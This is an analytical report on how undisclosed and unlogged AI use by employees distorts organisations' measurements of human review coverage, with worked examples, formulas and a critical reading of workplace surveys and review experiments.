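# Undisclosed AI use at work and the measurement of human review

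## What review coverage is, and what counts as undisclosed AI use

Review coverage is the share of an organisation's recorded AI-assisted work that a person has checked. Organisations whose staff use AI tools to draft reports, answer customers or write software usually want someone to check the results before they go out. The record of this work often depends on what staff choose to report, and many employees and freelancers say in surveys that they use AI without telling the people they work for. What they make this way is left out of the record, so the coverage figure describes only part of what the organisation produces with AI.

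### Why organisations count human review

Handing a task to an AI tool takes seconds, but reading the output still takes a person's time. Organisations count reviews to find out whether their checking keeps pace with their delegation. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), an article about the people who do this checking, says that organisations want, for legal and reputational reasons, a person who answers for the AI's work and has the authority to overturn it. A policy that allows AI drafting on condition that someone reads the draft is also worth little if nobody reads it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors cause heavy losses, describes human review as a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance.

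Software teams counted reviews before AI tools wrote much of their code, and their records give some evidence that review helps prevent bugs. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports Bavota and Russo's finding that unreviewed code changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. Bavota and Russo compared existing changes and did not run an experiment, so part of the difference may come from the kind of change that tends to skip review.

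AI tools have since given reviewers more to check. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate productivity, but they do show how much reviewers have to read. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic.

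Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar strain in leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose while the number of human review comments per line fell. Fewer comments need not mean less reading, since clean code gives reviewers little to comment on, but the decline is what we would expect if reviewers were overloaded.

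*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. One of the measures it proposes is for AI companies to record, for every AI-generated output or a random sample, whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was, what defects it had and when someone found them. The paper rates this as the most laborious of its measures of oversight, partly because a company has to build a system for tagging AI work before it can collect any data.

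Each organisation has to measure for itself how much people review in their ordinary work, because the research literature offers little basis for a typical rate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, treats the review of outputs as key to overseeing any AI system, but finds that most research on the subject is either conceptual argument or controlled studies with artificial tasks.

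### What goes into the count

An *AI output* is a finished piece of work, such as a report, an email or a code change, to which an AI tool contributed a material part. The meaning of "material" is a convention, which the organisation must set before it counts anything. For example, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard for recording which lines of a program came from AI, labels the origin of code as human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI tool edited. A firm that counts every mixed piece as an AI output will get a much longer list than a firm that leaves out the lightly edited ones, even if their staff worked in the same way.

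Measured coverage also depends on the size of the unit. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) examined updates to software packages, the ready-made components that programmers build into their own products. Reviewers had covered all of the changed code in 11.0% of the updates, only part of it in 52.5% and none of it in 36.5%. Coverage was therefore 11.0% if an update counts only when reviewers covered all of its changed code, and 63.5% if any review is enough. It was 27.2% if the measure is the share of changed code that reviewers covered in the median update.

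The finished piece is the more useful unit for AI work because someone hands it over and answers for it. Bodkin and colleagues similarly define a contribution to research at AI companies by its purpose and effect, so hundreds of separate code changes, or hundreds of AI agents running at once, can count as a single contribution with identifiable people responsible for it.

When the unit of review is large, an item marked "reviewed" may have been read very unevenly. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) measured this for pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit to colleagues for approval, and counted a file as reviewed if it had received comments. Reviewers covered every file when there were two, and a smaller proportion as the number of files grew. A forty-page report may well be reviewed in the same way, with close attention to the opening pages and little to the appendix.

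"Reviewed" also needs a definition. Chan and colleagues point out that one company may use the word for a quick glance and another for a detailed audit, which makes the companies' figures hard to compare. Evidence of a review can also be weak. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, about two in five of the code changes counted as reviewed qualified only because someone other than the author had merged or committed them, which does not prove that this person read them. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase, but coverage here counts only checks by people.

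A *logged output* is an AI output that the organisation has recorded as one; all others are *unlogged*. Either the worker or the tool can make the record. A worker might tick a box or add a label when handing in the work. Under the Cursor standard, a coding tool records the file, the lines, the time and, if known, the model that produced them. A tool can do this only for work that passes through it, so if a developer pastes a function from a browser chatbot into the program, the record depends on the developer.

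Three ratios follow from these definitions:

- *Reported coverage* = reviewed logged AI outputs ÷ all logged AI outputs
- *True coverage* = reviewed AI outputs ÷ all AI outputs, logged and unlogged
- *Hidden share* (*h*) = unlogged AI outputs ÷ all AI outputs, logged and unlogged

An organisation can calculate its reported coverage from its own records. It cannot calculate true coverage or the hidden share this way, because both denominators include unlogged outputs. The numerator of true coverage is also unknown, because someone may still check an unlogged output. For example, an editor might correct an article that a chatbot wrote, believing it to be a colleague's. This is an *incidental review*, a check of an unlogged AI output by someone who takes it for human work. It counts towards true coverage, though no record connects it with AI.

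### Undisclosed, unapproved and unlogged use

Writers on the subject often use the term "shadow AI" but define it differently. The term comes from "shadow IT", which covers any hardware or software that employees use without the IT department's approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adopts a definition by Silic and colleagues, "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". *Dream machine* (2026), a work on the creative industries, defines it as using AI tools in one's job "without telling your employer". The first definition depends on whether the use is approved and the second on whether the employer has been told, so the same use can easily count as shadow AI under one but not the other.

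Press reports tend to conflate undisclosed AI use with unapproved use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, writes of office workers "secretly using banned AI tools", a phrase that does not cover workers who hide their use of a permitted tool or are open about using a banned one. TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* cites a finding by the consultancy Deloitte about UK workers who use generative AI without their employer's knowledge, and presents it as a case of workers bringing in their own tools, often without official approval. As the article reports it, the finding does not establish whose tools these workers used or whether their employer had forbidden them.

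A third property, whether anyone recorded the output, gets less attention, though it is the one that decides what enters the coverage figure. The terms are therefore kept apart here. *Undisclosed AI use* is use of AI in a piece of work that the worker does not reveal to the employer or client who receives it. *Unapproved AI use* is use of a tool that the employer has not authorised. *Unlogged* describes an AI output that is missing from the organisation's record. Each can occur without the other two:

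| Case | Disclosed? | Approved? | Logged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant drafts a client's report with her firm's licensed assistant and enters it in the firm's log. She does not tell the client. | No | Yes | Yes |
| An analyst summarises a set of documents with a chatbot that his employer has not authorised. He tells his manager and enters the summary in the log. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A team writes its meeting minutes with an approved assistant, as everyone in the office knows. Nobody records which minutes came from it. | Yes | Yes | No |

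The meeting minutes are probably the easiest of these cases to overlook. Nobody has broken a rule or kept a secret, yet the minutes are still missing from the count. Ordinary office software makes this likely. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists AI features embedded in enterprise platforms, along with personal accounts and consumer tools, among the channels that reduce what an organisation can see and audit. Programming has the same difficulty. *Agent Trace* (2026), a note on the Cursor standard by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, explains that the usual tools for tracing a program's history show that a line has changed, but not whether a person, an AI tool or both changed it. A developer who openly uses an approved assistant can therefore leave a history that looks like anyone else's.

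Undisclosed use still deserves the most attention. When workers use AI openly but don't log it, an organisation can get more of it logged by asking them to record their work or by having the tools record it. A worker who conceals AI use from the employer has a reason not to record it, and may choose a tool the employer cannot see.

These distinctions also limit what any single piece of evidence can show about the hidden share. Asking workers about secrecy would miss cases like the meeting minutes, where the AI use was undisclosed but not secret. Searching company laptops for forbidden tools would miss workers who don't disclose that they use a permitted one, and it may turn up the analyst, whose summary is already in the log. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey in which more employees had avoided revealing their AI use than had broken their employer's rules on it.

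### The example firm

A firm of 1,000 people finishes 10,000 pieces of work a month. It has defined what counts as a material part and as a review, and it applies both definitions consistently. Its log holds 2,000 AI outputs, all entered correctly. Reviewers checked 1,600 of these, so the firm reports 80% coverage.

The firm treats the other 8,000 pieces as human work. 7,000 of them are, but the remaining 1,000 are AI outputs that nobody logged and that the firm does not know about.

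| | Pieces of work per month | Known to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| All finished work | 10,000 | Yes |
| Logged AI outputs | 2,000 | Yes |
| Logged AI outputs that a person reviewed | 1,600 | Yes |
| Unlogged AI outputs | 1,000 | No |
| Unlogged AI outputs that a person reviewed | Not yet specified | No |

The 1,000 pieces come both from people who concealed their use of AI and from people who used it openly but didn't record it. A colleague may have read a piece closely before it went out, or it may have gone straight to a client. The task is to find these pieces and determine whether anyone reviewed them before they went out.

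## How undisclosed AI work distorts the coverage figure

Suppose one of the example firm's 1,000 unlogged outputs is a market summary that an analyst wrote with a chatbot on her own phone. She corrected two figures and sent it to her manager as her own work. Because the summary was not logged, it is missing from the 2,000 outputs in the denominator of reported coverage. If her manager reads it closely, that review is also missing from the 1,600 in the numerator, since the firm matches reviews only to logged outputs. The firm may still have a record of the review, filed under ordinary human work.

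### What can happen to an unlogged output

The summary may go to a client when only the analyst has looked at it. She may have checked it with some care. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. People who check only some of the time may leave much of their AI output unchecked, and people may overstate how much they check. The example firm counts a review only when a second person does it, so the summary remains unreviewed however careful the analyst was.

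If the manager does check the summary, he will probably believe that she wrote it, which makes his check an incidental review. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, tested whether managers at a consulting firm could tell when analysts had used ChatGPT. Two junior analysts prepared four research briefs without AI and then revised each one with ChatGPT. Of the 49 managers who rated the briefs without knowing how the analysts had made them, 78% thought ChatGPT had contributed to the revised versions, and 73% thought the same of the originals. Chance could easily have produced that difference. The analysts used ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, but there is little reason to expect text from its successors to be easier to spot.

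The manager may also recognise the summary as AI work and have it logged, but many reviewers lack the skill to do this. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Some people do much better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) describes a test in which expert annotators read sets of 60 articles, half of them AI-written, and reports that regular ChatGPT users detect its writing accurately. A firm whose reviewers use chatbots every day may therefore identify more of its unlogged AI work than a firm whose reviewers avoid them.

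AI use is harder to recognize when a person and a tool have both shaped the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that in software, prompting, generation, manual editing and testing can be so intertwined that a reviewer struggles to separate AI-assisted code from AI-authored code. Even a manager who is sure that an analyst used AI has to raise it with the analyst and record it, and may prefer to do neither.

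### The size and direction of the error

Let r_L stand for the share of logged AI outputs that a person reviewed, and r_U for the same share among unlogged ones. Reported coverage is simply r_L. Logged outputs make up a share 1 − *h* of all AI outputs and unlogged outputs make up the rest, so true coverage is the average of the two review rates, weighted by these shares:

True coverage = (1 − *h*) × r_L + *h* × r_U

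Subtracting this from r_L gives the error in the reported figure:

Reported coverage − true coverage = *h* × (r_L − r_U)

The example firm has a hidden share of one third, since 1,000 of its 3,000 AI outputs are unlogged. Suppose colleagues happened to review 300 of those 1,000, or 30%. True coverage is then 1,900 out of 3,000, or 63%, and the reported 80% is almost 17 percentage points too high. The formula gives the same result, one third of the difference between 80% and 30%.

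Even if a large share of AI work is unlogged, the coverage figure isn't distorted as long as people review that work as often as logged work. If they review it more often, the reported figure is too low.

| Unlogged outputs reviewed | True coverage | Error in the reported 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 53.3% | 26.7 points too high |
| 300 of 1,000 | 63.3% | 16.7 points too high |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80.0% | None |
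| 1,000 of 1,000 | 86.7% | 6.7 points too low |

If the firm knew the hidden share but nothing about r_U, it could conclude only that true coverage lies between (1 − *h*) × r_L and (1 − *h*) × r_L + *h*. Here those limits are 53% and 87%, the values in the top and bottom rows. The distance between the limits is always *h*, but the reported figure is rarely midway between them. It can be too high by as much as *h* × r_L and too low by at most *h* × (1 − r_L), so when reported coverage is high, it can overstate true coverage by much more than it can understate it, and at a reported 100% it can only overstate it.

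In practice the firm doesn't know how many of its other 8,000 pieces are AI outputs. If all of them are, true coverage could be anywhere from 16%, if people reviewed none of them, to 96%, if people reviewed every one. This range is too wide to be useful, which is the practical reason for estimating *h*.

Evidence from open-source software suggests that r_U isn't always the lower rate, although most organisations would probably expect it to be, since a review policy for AI work applies only to work known to be AI work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests that named an AI tool as co-author. When the contributor had not previously owned the code being changed, maintainers merged about 80% of these pull requests without any explicit review. Human-created pull requests from the same kind of contributor received the most feedback. A newcomer who didn't disclose the AI tool might therefore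 have received more review than one who did. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how routine the changes were, and some of the supposedly human pull requests may contain undisclosed AI code.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That result measures the length of reviews, whereas r_L and r_U depend on whether a review took place. Longer exchanges may also mean that the code had more problems.

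If the firm records reviews of all its work, it could use the review rate for the 8,000 supposedly human pieces as a first guess at r_U. The guess is reasonable if reviewers cannot tell which of those pieces came from AI. It will be too high if workers conceal their AI use mainly in work that nobody is likely to read.

Reviewers who do recognise AI work can also distort the figure. Suppose they identify 100 of the 300 unlogged outputs they check and enter them in the log. The log now has 2,100 outputs, of which people have reviewed 1,700, so reported coverage rises to 81%. True coverage is still 63%, because nobody has checked anything extra. Outputs that enter the log this way have always been reviewed, so adding them raises the reported figure whenever it is below 100%.

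### How the trend can mislead

Even if a coverage figure is too high, an organisation can use it to track whether review is improving, but only if the share of AI work that goes undisclosed and the review rate of that work stay roughly constant. A change in the rules can easily alter the undisclosed share.

Suppose the example firm requires a colleague to review every logged AI output before it goes out. Reviewers then check 95% of logged outputs. The rule also delays every logged output, which gives staff a reason not to log, and they stop logging 500 outputs a month that they continue to make with AI. Colleagues still review 30% of unlogged outputs.

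| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Logged AI outputs | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Logged AI outputs reviewed | 1,600 | 1,425 |
| Unlogged AI outputs | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Unlogged AI outputs reviewed | 300 | 450 |
| Hidden share | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Reported coverage | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| True coverage | 63.3% | 62.5% |

Reported coverage has risen by 15 points, while the number of AI outputs reviewed has fallen from 1,900 to 1,875. The rule would have raised true coverage to 73% if everyone had kept logging as before, but outputs dropped out of the log and cancelled the gain. At these review rates, that happens when about 460 outputs go unlogged.

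The firm would see its log shrink from 2,000 outputs to 1,500, but it could not tell from the log why, or whether true coverage had risen or fallen. If staff had responded to the rule by doing 500 pieces of work without AI, the firm would have 2,500 AI outputs, of which people had reviewed 1,725, and true coverage would have risen to 69%.

Conversely, more honest logging can make review appear to decline. Suppose that, under the old rule, staff start logging 500 of the 1,000 outputs they used to leave out, and that colleagues had reviewed 150 of these. Reported coverage drops from 80% to 70%, though the firm reviews as much as before. A manager whose bonus depends on the coverage figure would have little reason to encourage more honest logging.

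Stricter enforcement may also make the remaining unlogged work harder to recognise. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two groups of writers had the same chatbots, but only one group was warned that detection software would scan its texts. Judges compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and said which one a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The warned writers may have produced this small effect by disguising the AI's contribution or by relying on the AI less. A firm would welcome less reliance on AI, but disguised use would leave its reviewers with fewer clues.

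### Whether incidental review should count

The true coverage figures above give an incidental review the same weight as any other. The argument for this is that correcting a mistake has the same value whoever made it. If the manager corrects a wrong figure in the market summary, the client receives the right figure even though the manager blamed the analyst for the error. Many reviewers also say that they apply the same standard to everything. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 software practitioners after a review task in which some of the code carried an AI label. Twenty said that the label had not changed their approach or criteria, and one said they had soon decided "it's all code".

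The argument against is that reviewers interpret work according to who they think produced it. Another participant in the same experiment, a game developer, would assume that a colleague had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but would be suspicious of the same complexity from an AI tool. A reviewer who doesn't know that AI wrote the code gives it the benefit of the doubt meant for the colleague. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory of code review from practitioners' online discussions, proposes that scepticism towards AI code makes review deeper and more effective, while the polish of such code makes reviewers less attentive. Practitioners in those discussions also complain that they have nobody to ask about the intention behind AI code, because no human author formed it. These are opinions about what happens in review, and they could be tested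 by giving reviewers the same work with and without telling them that AI produced it.

Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to test whether people review code differently when it is labelled as AI-generated. All the code was human-written, taken from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT, with faults added. Participants from 20 organisations reviewed four short files in which some segments carried a label naming a fictional AI tool and the prompt supposedly used. The researchers rotated the labels so that different people saw the same segment with and without one. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 5 seconds (33%) on one six-line segment and 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line segment. The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of the jumps between the points where participants' eyes rested, and this did not change. The experiment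 did not assess whether looking longer helped anyone find the faults. Some of the extra time may have come from the prompt, which 14 participants used in their review and which would not accompany undisclosed AI output.

An earlier study by Tang and colleagues had a similar result. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants who knew that code was AI-generated searched and verified more, and their mental workload increased. The book recommends displaying the origin of code at the point of review, so that reviewers don't have to guess it. It cautions that the study used short fragments of code under laboratory conditions.

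Experiments that recorded reviewers' decisions have found less effect from AI labels. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. It varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was labeled as human or AI work. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the experiment found no statistically supported effect of the label. This is the most direct evidence on the dispute, since accepting an incorrect revision is a failure that review exists to prevent.

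In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) found a similar result among 447 software engineers at Microsoft, who each reviewed four pieces of code. An accompanying message said that AI had helped generate two of the pieces and had not helped generate the other two. This statement had no detectable effect on how many comments the engineers left or how they rated the code. Of these engineers, 98% used AI to write code themselves, so they may already be equally suspicious of all code. They may also have overlooked the statement, which was a single sentence in the message, and the researchers had no direct check on this. Comments and ratings are also limited measures of review, because an engineer can leave the same number of comments while missing a more serious bug.

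Text may differ from code, because fluent prose can look finished when it isn't. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), 297 people edited abstracts of computer science papers, some human-written and some AI-generated, for a bonus if reviewers later accepted the result. Editors who did not know the source changed an average of 245 characters in the AI abstracts and 310 in the human ones. They also found the AI abstracts more readable, and those who found an abstract readable edited it less. These results support the concern that fluent prose can look finished too soon, although editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones.

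Knowing the source did not make people edit the AI abstracts more heavily. Informed editors changed 210 characters on average and uninformed editors changed 245, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers, who never learned the source, accepted 77.3% of the AI abstracts from informed editors and 70.6% of those from uninformed editors. That gap is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is consistent with a small benefit from knowing what to look for.

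On this evidence, knowing about AI use can change how long reviewers look, but there is little sign so far that it changes what they let through. That favours giving incidental review nearly full credit as a way of catching errors. However, the evidence comes mostly from short pieces of code, and the results might well differ for a long report with plausible invented references.

Organisations want review to catch errors, but they also want a person to answer for the AI's work. A manager who believes he is reading his analyst's own writing has not agreed to do that. He has no reason to ask which tool she used or whether she gave it a client's data. Yang and colleagues make this point about consulting firms, where managers who don't know ChatGPT was used cannot add checks for its risks, such as breaches of confidentiality.

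It is sensible to count incidental reviews but show them separately. Before the new rule, the example firm's true coverage of 63% consisted of 53 points from reviews of logged outputs and 10 points from incidental ones. A reader who gives incidental review no credit can use the 53%, which is also the lower limit for a firm that knows its hidden share but not r_U. Whether incidental reviews are included matters more for the trend. The rule lowered coverage from 63.3% to 62.5% with them included, and from 53.3% to 47.5% without them.

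## What surveys say about employees who do not disclose AI use

Asking workers may be the simplest way to learn how common undisclosed AI use is, since the people who made the example firm's 1,000 unlogged outputs know about them even though the firm doesn't. Universities, consultancies and software companies have all run such surveys. The share of respondents who admit to undisclosed or unapproved use ranges from under a third to over two thirds, and much of this variation comes from differences in the questions and the respondents. These percentages are also shares of people, whereas the hidden share is a share of pieces of work, so a firm cannot simply use one of them as its own *h*.

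### The University of Melbourne and KPMG study

The largest of these surveys, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), reached 48,340 people in 47 countries. The researchers ran it online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with partial funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They recruited about 1,000 adults per country from commercial research panels and, in most countries, matched them to the population by age, gender and region. The 32,352 respondents who had jobs also answered questions about AI at work.

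Two of these questions concern disclosure. Respondents read "At your work, how often have you…" followed by a list of behaviours, including "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "presented AI-generated content as your own". A third item was about relying on AI output without evaluating it. The answers below come from employees who use AI.

| Behaviour at work | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
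|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided revealing AI use | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 45% | 16% | 39% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |

The study's best-known result is that 57% of employees have used AI in "non-transparent ways", a category that combines avoiding revealing AI use (61%) and presenting AI content as one's own (55%). It is unclear what the 57% measures. The share who did at least one of these things must be at least 61%, and the share who did both can be at most 55%, so it is neither of those. The two figures average 58%, so the 57% may be some kind of combined score.

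Melbourne Business School's summary of the study, *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, joins the two behaviours with "and", which a reader could easily take to mean that over half of employees did both. *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns*, an article for general readers by Gillespie and Lockey, gives the 61% and the 55% separately. The 61% is the better guide to undisclosed use, because the 55% who present AI text as their own may include people whose colleagues know they used AI.

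Both percentages include everyone who answered "rarely", so a worker who once didn't mention using a chatbot for an email counts towards the 61% as much as one who hides AI use every day. Without the "rarely" answers, the share who avoided revealing their AI use drops to 42%.

The figures also leave out people who don't use AI at work, who made up 27% of workers in the survey. If the other 73% all answered the question about revealing AI use, the results for the whole workforce are considerably lower:

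| Avoided revealing AI use | Ever | At least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 61% | 42% |
| All workers | about 45% | about 31% |

The same answers can therefore give a figure of about three in five or just under a third. A firm comparing itself with the study has to choose the row and column that match its own question.

Even the figure from the right row and column would not measure undisclosed AI use exactly. The question doesn't specify whom workers concealed their AI use from, so it covers people who told their manager but not a colleague. It also covers minor uses, since 45% of the employees who use AI counted voice assistants such as Siri among their main AI tools for work, and using one to set a reminder produces no AI output. The workers surveyed also included business owners (7%) and self-employed people (16%), who have no employer to tell, though they may have clients.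 For these reasons, 61% looks too high as an estimate of the share of people who conceal AI outputs from an employer. However, Gillespie and colleagues warn that respondents may have understated their misuse even though the survey was anonymous.

The average also hides large differences between countries. Each country contributed roughly the same number of respondents, regardless of population. In emerging economies, 72% of workers used AI at least every few months, compared with 49% in advanced ones. A firm in the Netherlands or Japan, where workers use AI relatively little, has no particular reason to expect the average result among its own staff.

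Gillespie and colleagues also compared employees by their organisation's rules on generative AI. Only 6% said that their organisation bans it, while 34% reported a policy that guides its use, 41% reported neither and 19% didn't know. Behaviour that breaks company rules, such as uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools, was most common among those who reported a ban (67%), followed by those with a guiding policy (56%), those who were unsure (38%) and those who reported neither (33%).

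Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. The percentages cover only employees who use AI, so they may exclude workers who obey a ban on generative AI while including those who ignore it. An employer may also have introduced a ban because staff were already uploading confidential files. And because the comparison measures rule-breaking, it doesn't show whether workers under a ban are more likely to conceal what they do, or whether a stricter rule would lead workers to keep work out of the example firm's log, as we assumed in the previous calculations.

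Sixty-six percent of employees who use AI have at some point relied on its output without evaluating it. This matters for review because the worker's own check is the only one an undisclosed output gets if nobody else reads it. Kelley and colleagues found that most people check AI output at least some of the time, which is compatible with the 66% figure because the same person can check on one day and not on the next. Gillespie and colleagues report concealment and unchecked reliance separately, so it is unclear whether the people who hide their AI use are also the ones who skip the check.

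### Newer results from Deloitte and WalkMe

In 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 25,000 workers in the UK to find out how they use generative AI, including use that leaders don't see (Williams, 2026). According to TechRadar, two thirds of the workers had used generative AI for work, and nearly a third of these users did so without their employer's knowledge. That is about a fifth of all the workers surveyed, well below the 31% to 45% that the Melbourne answers imply.

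Several differences could explain the lower figure. Deloitte's question, as TechRadar words it, is about hiding AI use from the employer, so it leaves out people who hide it only from colleagues. It also appears to be about what workers do now, whereas the Melbourne question covers anything they have ever done at work. The Deloitte survey is more recent and covers one country.

The wording "without their employer's knowledge" poses a separate problem because workers have to judge what their employer knows. An employee who uses the company's licensed assistant could reasonably answer that her employer knows, even if her reports are missing from the log.

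Deloitte has published other figures that sound similar but measure different things. In the UK findings from its 2026 human capital trends study, Deloitte reports that 44% of workers have used AI to automate part of their job, "often without their employer's knowledge". The 44% includes everyone who automated part of their job, and "often" does not specify how many did so without their employer's knowledge. Deloitte (2025) found in its TrustID workforce index that 43% of workers who had generative AI available at work broke their employer's AI policy by using unapproved tools. This result concerns approval rather than disclosure, but it suggests that giving staff an AI tool is not enough to stop them from using others.

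The 65% figure in Deloitte Ireland's *Nearly two thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026) measures only how people get access to AI. It covers people who use free tools or pay for a tool themselves. Some of them may be hiding their use, but employers can also encourage staff to use free chatbots, and 46% of companies in the same survey encouraged the use of generative AI.

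WalkMe, a business software company, has run a survey on AI at work for three years, and its results show the clearest change over time. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 48.7% of respondents admitted in 2025 to passing off AI-generated work as their own, compared with 32.5% of 2,037 working US adults in 2026. The share who had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell by a similar amount, from 45.2% to 28.3%. In a random sample of that size, chance would typically move a result by no more than about two points in either direction, so these declines are probably not just noise, though the two years' samples may have differed in other ways.

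WalkMe attributes the fall to workers becoming more comfortable with AI. If comfortable workers tell their managers that they use it, undisclosed use has fallen too. But "passing off" implies wrongdoing, and people may stop seeing their AI use that way once everyone around them uses AI. Someone who felt guilty in 2025 about submitting a chatbot's draft might consider the same draft ordinary work in 2026, and answer "no" without having told anyone. The result shows that fewer people admit to passing off AI work, but not whether more of them disclose it.

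### Why the surveys disagree

Several smaller surveys, mostly by companies with a commercial interest, have produced widely quoted percentages. Employment Hero, which sells staff management software, surveyed Gen Z workers. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* reports a survey of US workers by the marketing agency OutreachX. *UK senior leaders more likely to use Shadow AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a TrustedTech survey of 2,000 employees in the UK and the US. TechRound reports UK results from Microsoft and from the recruitment company SThree. The table compares these with the Deloitte and WalkMe surveys.

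| Sponsor | What people said | Who the percentage covers | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2026 | Use generative AI without their employer's knowledge | UK workers who use generative AI | Nearly a third | TechRadar |
| WalkMe, 2026 | Have passed off AI-generated work as their own | Working US adults | 32.5% | Lichtenberg |
| Employment Hero | Use AI without their employer's knowledge | Gen Z workers | 42% | Employment Hero |
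| OutreachX | Have used AI without telling a manager | US workers | 45% | BetaNews |
| TrustedTech, 2026 | Use unapproved AI tools | UK employees below decision-maker level | 31% | Lagonsin |
| TrustedTech, 2026 | Use unapproved AI tools | UK senior leaders | 62% | Lagonsin |
| SThree | Depend on unauthorised AI tools to speed up tasks | UK respondents | 39% | TechRound |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Use unapproved generative AI tools | Workers with generative AI available at work | 43% | Deloitte |
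| Microsoft | Have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | UK employees | 71% | TechRound |

The first four rows of the table concern disclosure and the other five concern approval. The disclosure results are fairly close, ranging from about 32% to 45%, and the two highest results, 62% and 71%, are both about unapproved tools. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from using the name "shadow AI" for two different questions. Undisclosed and unapproved use can each occur without the other, so an approval figure can't be used to estimate undisclosed use, even as a rough upper limit.

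Similar results may also have different bases. Deloitte's "nearly a third" and WalkMe's 32.5% are nearly equal, but Deloitte counted only people who use generative AI, while WalkMe's result apparently covers all working adults. On the same base, WalkMe's figure would be about 1.5 times Deloitte's.

In TrustedTech's survey, senior leaders were twice as likely as employees below decision-maker level to use unapproved tools, so a survey that reached more managers would produce a higher total. Just over half of the leaders (51%) also worried about their employees using such tools. In the Melbourne study, misuse of AI was more common among younger workers and those with high incomes, even after Gillespie and colleagues allowed for how often people used AI. A firm that looks for unlogged outputs only among its junior staff could easily miss a large part of them.

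The period a survey asks about also matters. Microsoft's 71% includes anyone who had ever used an unapproved consumer tool at work, and 51% said they still did so every week. The weekly number is more relevant to a monthly coverage figure.

Survey sponsors may have a commercial interest in the results. Lichtenberg notes that WalkMe sells a remedy for the problems its survey describes, and a company can choose which findings to publicise. This is a reason to treat the surveys with caution, but not to ignore them. WalkMe reported a sharp fall in the behaviour it asked about, and one of the highest figures came from the Melbourne study, which university researchers ran independently of their corporate funder.

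### The gap between worker and firm surveys

Another possible sign of secret use is that workers report far more AI use than firms do, though this gap alone does not prove that employees are hiding it. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and their co-authors, reports that 35% to 40% of Americans used AI on the job according to worker surveys, while the main survey of firms found adoption of only 5% to 7%.

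However, a gap of this kind can arise even when nobody hides their AI use. For example, suppose an economy has ten firms. One uses AI openly and has 500 employees, half of whom work with it. The other nine have ten employees each and don't use AI. A survey of firms would find that 10% use AI, while a survey of workers would find that 42% do (250 out of 590).

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but account for 56% of employment, and that they are the most likely to use AI. About 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau's survey of firms put AI adoption at 18%, while 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work.

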